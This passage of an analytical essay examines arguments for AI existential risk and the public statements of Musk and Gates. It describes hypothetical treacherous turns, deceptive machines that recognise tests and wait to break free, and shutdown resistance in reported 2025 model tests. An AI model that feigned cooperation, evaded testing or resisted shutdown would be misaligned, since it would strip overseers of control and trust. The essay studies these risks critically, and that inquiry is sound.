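| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 4.4 times |
| 0 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
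| −0.25 | 1.4 times | 1.07 times |

With *k* = 0.25, the advantage keeps growing and would be more than fiftyfold by month 72, if the model still applied. With *k* = −0.25, the follower nearly catches up. A small head start therefore becomes decisive only if improvement is explosive, so Thorstad's objections to fast growth also apply to this step.

Even a fiftyfold advantage in AI research might not be decisive. The pi machine would still need electricity, factories and a way to defeat governments, and rivals might copy its methods. Bostrom acknowledged that other powerful agents would complicate the reasons for seizing resources in ways nobody fully understood.

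LeCun made the stronger claim that a machine designed only to neutralize a hostile one would win every time if it had similar computing power. He argued that specialized machines always beat general ones. His claim assumes that people have built the defender in time and that it is trustworthy. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took Russell to be worried that armed defenders could also have the wrong goals. LeCun compared the defenders to police with authority only over AI systems. Defensive AI may well help, but people would still have to solve the alignment problem for the defenders.

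### Good behavior while weak

Developers could test a machine designed to calculate digits of pi in isolation and release it only if it behaved well. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes how this could fail. While the machine is weak, it depends on its makers for computers and electricity, so cooperating helps it calculate more digits. Once it is strong enough to take what it needs, cooperation no longer helps, and it may stop cooperating. Bostrom calls this change in behavior a treacherous turn.

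Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of breaking free if it tries today and a 90% chance if it tries in a year, but its makers have a 20% chance of replacing its goal before then. Waiting gives it a 72% chance of success (0.8 × 0.9), so it has good reason to wait. If the chance of replacement were 99%, waiting would give it only a 0.9% chance, and it would do slightly better to try at once. It would probably fail, and the attempt would warn people. The treacherous turn therefore depends on the machine expecting to keep its goal long enough to benefit from waiting.

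In some versions of the argument, the machine doesn't bide its time or deceive anyone. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could achieve the same goal more reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Tests on the weaker machine wouldn't have revealed this plan, because the machine hadn't thought of it yet.

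Testing can be quite informative about whether a machine is planning a treacherous turn, provided that a deceptive machine would sometimes slip up. Suppose that testers begin with even odds that a machine is hiding its aims, and that such a machine would slip up in 5% of tests. If the machine passes 100 independent tests, the probability that it is hiding its aims falls below 1%. But if a deceptive machine would always pass, a clean record does nothing to distinguish it from a safe one. Testing is therefore least informative about a machine that can recognize every test, and a superintelligence might be able to do that.

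### Why there might be no second attempt

LeCun expected mistakes with AI "as with any new technology", citing early jetliners that lost wings and early cars without seat belts. Cars and aircraft did become much safer, largely because engineers studied accidents and changed the designs. They could do so because even a terrible crash leaves nearly all of humanity alive, and wreckage can't act to obstruct an investigation.

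Bostrom thought that experience with weaker AI could mislead people about superintelligence. In his story, driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents at first, then become safer as they become smarter. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers apply that conclusion to a general AI that has also behaved better with each improvement, and they release it. The conclusion was correct for weak systems, but it fails for a system that can choose when to stop cooperating.

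People can learn from accidents only if they can still change the design afterwards. The pi machine would have a reason to prevent that, because with a new goal it would calculate fewer digits. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, explained his conclusion that people would get only one chance to give such a machine the right aims. If faulty brakes kill a car's passengers, the manufacturer can recall the other cars, but nobody could recall a superintelligence that had a decisive lead.

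People might not be able to switch off a superintelligence either. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell complained that people who propose this assume the machine would be too stupid to think of the possibility. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that confinement may only delay the danger, because once one team builds and confines such a machine, less careful teams are probably close behind.

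In the 2019 debate, LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which he offered as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that the example proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system with billions of users. Both were partly right. Facebook did choose a bad objective, and it could replace that objective because it still controlled the system.

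Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. That standard would be reasonable for most machines, but if the remaining 0.1% is a chance of killing everyone, it amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, not counting the loss of future generations.

Bostrom's claim that people would have only one chance depends on the earlier steps in his argument. If AI improves gradually and no system gets a decisive lead, people will see many failures they can survive and study. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into another company's systems, were failures of this kind. Bostrom's claim applies to the first failure that people can't undo, and the lessons from smaller failures might or might not be enough to prevent it.

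### The argument since 2014

In his book, Bostrom joked that the expected date of human-level AI had been receding by one year per year. On his website, he now describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They reason from how companies train large models, which is by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Researchers understand little of how the result works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.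 Similarly, a model could perform well in training and still end up with a goal its makers never intended.

LeCun had said that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares's account answers this better than the pi example does, because in it competent designers could try to build in good goals and fail without noticing. LeCun's assurance that people can directly modify a machine's objective is also less reassuring, since changing what a model is rewarded for doesn't guarantee a particular change in what it aims at.

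The argument gives good reason to think alignment could fail, but weaker reason to think failure is nearly certain. The mismatch might be small, or researchers might find it while they can still correct it. Even people who work closely on the problem give much lower figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He called the risk from existing models low but said that Anthropic had no solution to alignment for superintelligent AI and was not close to one.

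Another objection is that present models pick up human concepts by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Bostrom had thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi than one with human values, but that now looks doubtful, at least for language models. A model asked how to make a sponsor happy can explain why putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain is not what the sponsor had in mind. This makes it less likely that an AI would cause a disaster by taking an instruction too literally.

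A machine can understand a value without acting on it, though. Bostrom's electrode machine might know that its sponsor would object, just as a swindler needs to understand what honest people expect. Human concepts should make it easier to specify a good goal and train a model toward it, but they don't guarantee that the model will adopt that goal or keep to it in situations unlike its training.

Recent tests mainly provide evidence about self-preservation. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that, in some test situations, models disobeyed direct commands to prevent their shutdown or replacement, even when doing so would lead to human deaths. This is evidence against the idea that only evolution can produce such behavior, but it doesn't establish what caused the behavior. A model might be working out that shutdown would defeat its goal, as in Russell's example, or it might be imitating the many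 stories in which machines resist shutdown.

The design of a test also affects what people can infer from it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined a story told by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about a chatbot that tried to avoid replacement. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But the testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had given it material that pointed out a way to survive. When Quanta asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he instead gave Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it must survive to achieve what people ask of it. The test is reasonable evidence that a model can act on a survival subgoal when its instructions strongly favor it. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use,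 and no evidence about whether one system could gain a decisive lead.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. People could sign without agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is nearly certain. They might think the chance was one in ten, or simply object to companies making the decision alone.

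Gates and Musk are not among the ten people listed first as initial signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement for the institute. The ten include Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political strategist Steve Bannon. Gates and Musk are unlikely to have been among the first to sign, because either name would have been an obvious one to advertise, but ten names are too few to rule it out.

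## Elon Musk's warnings from 2014 to 2025

Musk began warning about AI in public in 2014, the year Bostrom's book appeared. Much of what he has said since briefly restates Bostrom's conclusion, but he has also argued that competition pushes companies to build AI before anyone knows it is safe. He later helped found OpenAI and then founded a rival, xAI, so critics often respond to his warnings by pointing to these companies.

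### "Summoning the demon"

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he thought the outcome could be dangerous. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had already invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person.

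Musk followed with two Twitter posts in early August, which Pasick (2014) reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In the first, he recommended *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so Musk was imagining that humanity's role might end once the machines were running.

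Musk gives no argument in either post. His nuclear comparison conveys how bad the outcome might be, but the word "potentially" leaves open how likely it is. He makes a claim about likelihood only in the second post.

Musk's best-known remark came on October 24, 2014, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference on aeronautics. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether the technology was nearly ready. In the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he answers neither question. He said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to favor national and perhaps international oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and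 holy water, which he said "doesn't work out".

In Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon, the demon stands for loss of control and the man with the holy water for developers who trust their safeguards too much. Bostrom had given reasons why safeguards might fail against a superintelligence, but Musk gave none. Musk was also more tentative than the coverage suggested. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that he had spoken "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had offered his ranking of threats as a guess.

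### Safety research and OpenAI

In January 2015 Musk signed an open letter on AI that was much milder than anything he had said himself. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that the potential benefits of AI were huge and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it recommended more research to achieve this. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or ask for a pause or regulation. This helps explain why Bostrom, Russell and LeCun could all sign it, along with Hinton, Bengio and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

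Four days after the letter's release, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. He said he agreed with the leading researchers who were saying AI safety was important. CSER (2015), a research center at Cambridge that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical work. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control. It set aside another $1.5 million for a center run by Oxford and Cambridge, with additional funding from the Open Philanthropy Project. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was one of the two recipients.

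Musk was soon involved in building AI as well. In an email of May 25, 2015 (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*), Sam Altman told him that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible. Altman thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. In December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its funders, including both men, had committed $1 billion, and it promised to share any patents with the world.

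Musk gave his public reason in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and "we think probably many is good". *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes this exchange and argues against it with a parable in which both hemispheres end up in "very predictable smithereens". Spreading AI widely is a sensible defense against one company or government that would use it to dominate everyone else, but it also raises the risk of a machine that nobody can control, because each additional developer could build one.

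In private, Musk seems to have worried a good deal about domination. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be "really bad news" if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote that he feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

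Musk's two fears therefore call for different remedies. Someone who mainly fears a dictatorship will want several strong competitors, but if the main fear is loss of control, it is better to have fewer developers, moving more slowly. Founding OpenAI made more sense as a response to the fear of dictatorship.

### Asking for regulation before the harm

Musk gave his most complete warning on July 15, 2017, when he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He also gave two arguments for regulating AI, which appear in *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, e-Discovery Team's transcript of his answers on the subject.

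The first is that governments usually regulate an industry only after bad things have happened and the public has complained, and companies' resistance then delays the rules for years. Musk said this had been tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because they harmed some people without threatening society as a whole. He thought a government that waited for AI to cause harm would act too late. He complained that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people".

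This is Bostrom's point about having no second attempt, applied to law. It is a good argument if AI can cause a disaster that people can't recover from, but Musk's only support for that premise was his "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", which his audience couldn't check.

His second argument was about competition, and it went roughly like this:

1. A company that doesn't build AI will lose to a competitor that does.
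2. So every company has to build it, and shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster.
3. No company can afford to slow down alone.
4. A regulator can make all of them stop until it is convinced that going on is safe.

This argument has merit even without superintelligence, because it would apply to any product that rewards companies for moving fast and harms people who didn't buy it. The main difficulty is that Musk wanted to slow "all the teams in the game", but a national regulator can slow only the companies in its jurisdiction. Chalmers's West Point audience had raised the same problem about foreign powers.

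Musk didn't use the word "singularity" in these answers, but The Sociable's *AI is so ethereal that people don’t understand its ‘existential risk’* (2017) reported them as concerns about "an Artificial Intelligence singularity". He also predicted that robots would do everything better than people, himself included. He began his plea for regulation while discussing job losses, so the governors heard about unemployment and the end of civilization within a few minutes. Zuckerberg was among those who criticized the speech. Fortune (2017) found Musk more pragmatic a few weeks later.

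In February 2018 Musk came closer to Bostrom's reasoning in a reply to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had made light of his warnings. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) quotes the reply. Musk wrote that Pinker had failed to distinguish narrow AI, such as the software in a car, from general AI, which has vastly more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. An open-ended one, like that of Bostrom's pi machine, can never be fully satisfied. That is a reason to fear machines that have one, but Musk didn't explain why a general AI would have to. A machine with broad abilities might still have a limited task.

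Two weeks later, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he said that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", without the "potentially" he had used in 2014. He again limited the claim to superintelligence. Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’* quotes him more fully, as saying that narrow AI would lead to job losses and better weapons but was "not a species-level risk".

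This time Musk had some evidence. He described how DeepMind's AlphaGo program went from losing to fairly good Go players to beating world champions within six to nine months, and how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat it 100 games to none. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) reported that AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level after about 70 hours. This is good evidence that a machine can go from below to above human ability quickly, and it fits Sandberg's point that people tend to notice this late. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. Most tasks a superintelligence would need to do, such as running a laboratory or outwitting a government, don't give such quick and reliable feedback.

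Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue for oversight. Nobody would let just anyone build warheads, he said, so it was "insane" to have no regulator for something more dangerous. His conclusion follows if AI is more dangerous, but the comparison doesn't prove that it is. A regulator of superintelligence would also have to judge a machine that didn't yet exist, whereas the effects of warheads are well known.

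Musk, who had co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, proposed another remedy. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, an interview from late 2018, he said that humans must merge with machines to keep up. He argued that *Homo sapiens* crowded other primates into small pockets of the Earth once it became much smarter than they were, and that a more intelligent machine might do the same to people. This analogy assumes that machines would compete for resources as an expanding species does, which LeCun disputes.

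Even if Musk was right about the danger, implants might not help much. They would let a person exchange information with a machine more quickly, but the brain would still think at the same speed. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, the person might be in charge only in name. The implants would also have to be ready before superintelligence.

### The pause letter and xAI

By 2023 Musk had left OpenAI and fallen out with it. That February he complained that he had meant it to be an open-source nonprofit and a "counterweight to Google", but that it had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public, and about a week later Musk signed a second open letter.

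The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and independent experts should write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. The signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, and the total later passed 31,000.

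Musk signed a request for research in 2015 and a request to stop in 2023. The later letter, too, gave little of the argument for catastrophe and referred readers to Bostrom, Russell and others for it. It relied more on the claim that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. Musk had told the governors something similar. The letter was also harder to defend because he founded xAI that same year to build large models of his own.

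Musk continued to call for restraint after founding an AI company. At a closed meeting with US senators in September 2023, he raised concerns about data centers large enough to see from space, according to a person in the room (Edgerton, 2023). He also said he had discussed the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China.

### What the percentages refer to

At a debate at the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said of AI that there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. Windows Central noted that he didn't explain how he had reached the figure. Musk also said that the likely benefits outweighed the danger.

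Musk had largely borrowed his estimate from Hinton, so it adds little to Hinton's own. It also lacked a date. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave Hinton's figure as a 10% chance within twenty years, or roughly half a percent a year. The same 10% spread over several centuries would be a much smaller annual risk. Other researchers in that article disagreed widely. LeCun put the danger below that of an asteroid strike, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.999999%. Such wide disagreement among people who know the field suggests that a figure such as 10% is not a measurement and mostly reflects how seriously its author takes the arguments.

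At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a chance, which could be "10 to 20%, that it goes bad". He had given the same range in March for human extinction. But AI could go bad without ending humanity, through mass unemployment, dictatorship or a terrible war. If he meant to include such outcomes, his estimate for extinction alone must have fallen since March. More likely he wasn't distinguishing them. According to Quartz, he also said AI was getting ten times better every year, which would make it 10,000 times better in four years, but in that remark he didn't say what he was measuring.

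### Why he built what he feared

Musk unveiled xAI's Grok 4 on a livestream on July 9, 2025, calling it the smartest AI in the world. He then asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" and said it would most likely be good. PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) quotes him as saying he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be good, because in that case "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

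That is an honest reason to want to watch, but it doesn't justify building AI, since a bad outcome would also harm people who never shared his curiosity. His better justification, from the governors' meeting and the OpenAI emails, is that others will build AI whatever he does, so a builder who takes the danger seriously should be among them. The safety researcher Allison Duettmann made a similar argument to Preliasco in 2018, saying that nobody could stop states and companies from developing advanced AI, so the important thing was to make sure they did it responsibly. OpenAI funder Reid Hoffman argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that people with deep safety concerns were leading the field and should stay ahead.

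At the Grok launch, Musk also described how he hoped to make his own AI safe. Engadget (2025) reports that he compared AI to a "super genius child" who will eventually outsmart its parents but can be raised by them to be truthful and honorable. A day earlier, xAI had removed posts in which Grok made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Even by that account, xAI had not managed to give a fairly weak model values that held up when users pushed against them, and it would have to do much better with a superintelligence.

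### Self-interest and inconsistency

Critics accuse Musk of warning about AI when warnings suit his business. OpenAI, which he is suing, says that he demanded majority ownership and full control, left when he didn't get them, and now wants a court to hold back a competitor. OpenAI isn't neutral, but it has published documents to support its account, including the registration of a for-profit company that Musk set up in September 2017 as a possible new structure for OpenAI. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he argued that joining Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". However, in an email quoted by Transformer, he told Brockman and Sutskever to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit".

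The pause letter could also have served Musk's interests, because it would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-4 while leaving a newcomer free to catch up to that level. At the 2017 meeting where he asked for AI regulation, he first asked some governors to lift the laws that prevent Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017).

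Self-interest doesn't explain the early warnings nearly as well. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons more than a year before OpenAI existed and about nine years before he founded xAI. The $10 million went to outside researchers and bought him no share in a company. Thousands of people with no rival laboratory signed the same letters. He may well have believed the warnings and also noticed when they served his interests.

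Musk was not necessarily inconsistent in building AI while asking regulators to stop everybody, because he could want a rule for everyone without following it alone. A fishing crew, for example, can support a catch limit and keep fishing until there is one. If he was right that a company can't slow down by itself, his argument supports doing both.

Joining a race can make it more dangerous, though. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if Musk stays out, and 10% if he enters and wins because he is more careful. Suppose also that he has a one-in-five chance of winning, and that his entry makes the other companies hurry, which raises the risk by *d* percentage points if one of them wins. The total risk after he enters is

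0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (20 + *d*) = 18 + 0.8*d* percent

so entering reduces the risk only if *d* is less than 2.5 points. The numbers are invented, but the defense clearly depends on two things: the newcomer must be substantially safer than the others, and it must not speed them up much. OpenAI itself began as a counterweight to Google, and Musk later came to see it as a danger that needed a competitor of its own.

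Musk's record on the first condition is poor. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) found that xAI had published no system card a week after the launch. A system card is a report in which a developer describes how it tested a model for dangerous abilities and behavior, and publishing one was normal practice in the industry. The need to stay in the race is a much weaker argument for skipping the report than for building a powerful model, since xAI's competitors were publishing theirs and were still ahead or close behind. The missing report is the most damaging fact in the case against Musk because it undermines the one justification that would reconcile his conduct with his fears.

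It still isn't evidence that the fears are mistaken. Musk's motives matter when he asks people to take his word, as he did when he told the governors about the AI he had seen or gave odds without a method. Listeners can reasonably discount those statements. But his argument about competition is equally strong or weak whoever makes it, and Bostrom's arguments never depended on Musk. A complete defense of Musk's conduct wouldn't support the warning either, because it would show only that he acted reasonably given his beliefs about AI, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

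## Bill Gates's view from 2015 to early 2026

Gates's best-known statement on AI is a five-sentence reply he wrote on Reddit on January 28, 2015, during his third question-and-answer session on the site. A user called beastcoin had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could help protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduced the exchange. Gates did not address encryption, but wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence".

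Gates said machines that are not superintelligent will first do a lot of jobs for people, which "should be positive if we manage it well". "A few decades after that", he said, their intelligence will be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and some others, and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

This claim is much milder than Musk's warning about summoning a demon. The phrase "existential threat" was the questioner's, and Gates gave no estimate of the threat's size. He didn't mention a singularity or machines that improve themselves. His "few decades" also start when machines are already doing many jobs, not in 2015, so he was probably thinking of mid-century or later. Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow human-level AI within months. The two timetables aren't strictly comparable, because machines could do many jobs while still well short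 of human level, but Gates's gives people much longer to prepare.

Headlines made Gates sound more frightened than his own words did. Despite its title, TechRadar's *Scared of robots* called his stance "somewhat more measured" than that of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had suggested that advanced AI could end the human race. The Fiscal Times (2015) described Gates as worrying about the rise of the machines. Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* (2015) joined his answer to a sentence about being "very careful about artificial intelligence". That sentence isn't in his reply and appears to come from Musk's remarks at MIT.

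None of these headlines uses the word "singularity", which came into the coverage through Musk. After Gates's answer, TheBlaze (2015) reminded readers that Musk had said earlier that month that people should worry about the computer singularity. Gates had just said he agreed with Musk, so readers could easily assume he shared that fear.

He came closer to Musk's position two months later at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference in China, where the two men discussed AI with Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is very difficult. He said AI could be "catastrophically bad" and that people should put vastly more effort into making it safe than into advancing it. According to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence*, Gates said he took the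 risk no less seriously and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Liu (2015), in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, also reported that Gates agreed with Musk and called Musk's investment in AI "very good".

This is better evidence that Gates took the catastrophic case seriously than the Reddit answer is. But CSER was paraphrasing him, and he could have agreed with Musk about how serious the risk is without accepting Musk's view of how to divide the effort.

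Gates was also enthusiastic about AI throughout this period. Cosmos reported that he outlined Microsoft's own plans for AI during the 2015 Reddit session. In March 2016 he held a fourth session, which Hutt (2016) summed up in *Bill Gates on Reddit* as agreement with Musk and Hawking. That June he again recommended Bostrom's book, along with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI* (2016) quotes him calling AI "the most exciting thing going on". His more reassuring tone in 2023 was therefore partly a change of emphasis.

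### The essay of March 2023

In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test, by answering questions it hadn't been specifically trained to answer. He expected this to take two or three years, but recalled in *The Age of AI has Begun* that it took a few months. In September the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and an outside expert gave its whole exam the highest possible score. Gates called it the most important advance since the graphical user interface, which he had first seen in 1980.

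Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*, reported on Gates's essay on March 21. The essay is mostly about health, education and office work, but Gates also asked whether a machine might decide that humans are a threat or stop caring about them. He answered "Possibly," but thought the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier.

Gates had no doubt that superintelligence was coming. He thought it would arrive once developers could generalize a learning algorithm and run it at the speed of a computer, which "could be a decade away or a century away". He noted that a signal in the brain travels at 1/100,000 the speed of one in a silicon chip. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a machine would do a year's thinking in about five minutes, though the speed of thought depends on much more than the speed of signals. He thought such machines would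 probably be able to set their own goals, and he asked whether people should try to prevent anyone from ever developing them.

Gates expected innovation to speed up because a large global industry was turning its attention to AI. This expectation is the modest form of the accelerating change thesis. In his account, people would develop superintelligence themselves. He didn't suggest that AI would design better AI, so he was forecasting superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

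Gates thought the recent breakthroughs had not brought such machines substantially closer, because AI still didn't control the physical world and couldn't establish its own goals. The point about goals is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's pi machine is dangerous even though it doesn't choose its final goal either.

Gates's own story about the exam gives a small reason to question his calm. He had just overestimated by years how long one advance would take, so he had reason to be less sure about the timing of the next, though one exam is only weak evidence. He also sounded less worried about superintelligence than he had in 2015, even though the early end of his range, 2033, was probably sooner than anything he had implied then.

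He again named *Superintelligence* as one of three books that had shaped his thinking, though he said he didn't agree with everything in them. Pringle (2023), in *'It won't solve the challenges'*, quotes Musk's dismissive response to the essay on Twitter, which recalled early meetings with Gates: "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." Musk didn't identify a mistake, so his remark is little help in judging which of them is right.

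### Against a pause, for a warning

The two men disagreed more substantially about the pause letter that Musk signed in late March. In a Reuters interview published on April 4, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023), Gates said it was hard to see how a pause could work globally. He didn't think asking "one particular group to pause" would solve the problem, and he preferred to "identify the tricky areas". He also said he didn't understand who could stop, whether every country would agree, or "why to stop".

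Whether every country would agree is a serious practical question, and Musk had faced it too when he called for regulation in 2017. But Gates was a little unfair to the letter, which had not singled out one group. By asking why anyone should stop, he also questioned whether the danger justified a pause at all.

He gave a fuller reason in July. He wrote that criminals would keep building new tools, as would people who wanted to use AI to design nuclear weapons or bioterror attacks, so defenders had to keep going too. This is a good argument against stopping defenders from using AI, but a weaker one against the letter, because security teams could have kept using existing models during the six-month pause. A longer pause would have been riskier, because less scrupulous developers might have caught up.

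Gates also had a financial reason to oppose a pause. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, pointed out that Gates still owned part of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. Musk had a financial reason to support a pause, though neither man's interest is evidence about whether it was a good idea.

Gates signed a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released it in May 2023. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him under his private office, Gates Ventures, and Henshall's article confirms that he had signed by July 11. The center said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it verified signatories by email or personal contact. Two Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, also signed. The names near the top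 of the list include two co-founders of xAI but not Musk.

Gates's opposition to a pause doesn't mean he thought the worst case was fanciful. But his signature on the statement about extinction risk doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was or what he thought would cause it. Someone who mainly feared engineered diseases could have signed without believing that a machine would ever escape control.

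### Cars, calculators and nuclear weapons

In his July essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates discussed five dangers: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, job losses, biased or invented answers, and students who never learn to write. He argued that societies had handled comparable problems before. After the first car crash, people introduced speed limits, safety standards, licenses and drunk-driving laws rather than banning cars. Some math teachers feared calculators, while others used them to focus on the thinking behind arithmetic. People learned to recognize email scams, and he thought they could learn to recognize deepfakes too.

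These comparisons work fairly well for the five dangers. A deepfake on the morning of an election could do lasting damage, but voters and lawmakers could still change the rules afterwards. If an AI gives a student a false answer or a company replaces its clerks too quickly, people can also see what went wrong and try something else.

They work much less well for a machine that people can't switch off. LeCun's comparison with early cars and jetliners has the same weakness, because people remained in charge after those failures. More examples of this kind would not help, since recovering from small failures teaches people very little about a failure they can't recover from.

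Gates partly recognized this. He wrote that he was not addressing what would happen when people developed an AI that could learn any subject, and he again asked whether anyone should build a "super AI" at all. He thought these long-term questions should not distract from more immediate risks. Fortune (2023) exaggerated his confidence by reporting that he was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. Journalists had also misrepresented his view in 2015, when they exaggerated his alarm.

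He was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Near the start of the essay, he asked what would happen if a future AI decided it no longer needed humans and wanted to get rid of them. He called this and two other questions, about jobs and elections, fair, then cited the history of cars and computers as a good reason to think people could deal with all three. He excluded superintelligence only several paragraphs later. The precedents may well support his conclusion about jobs and elections, but he had no basis for extending it to a hostile superintelligence.

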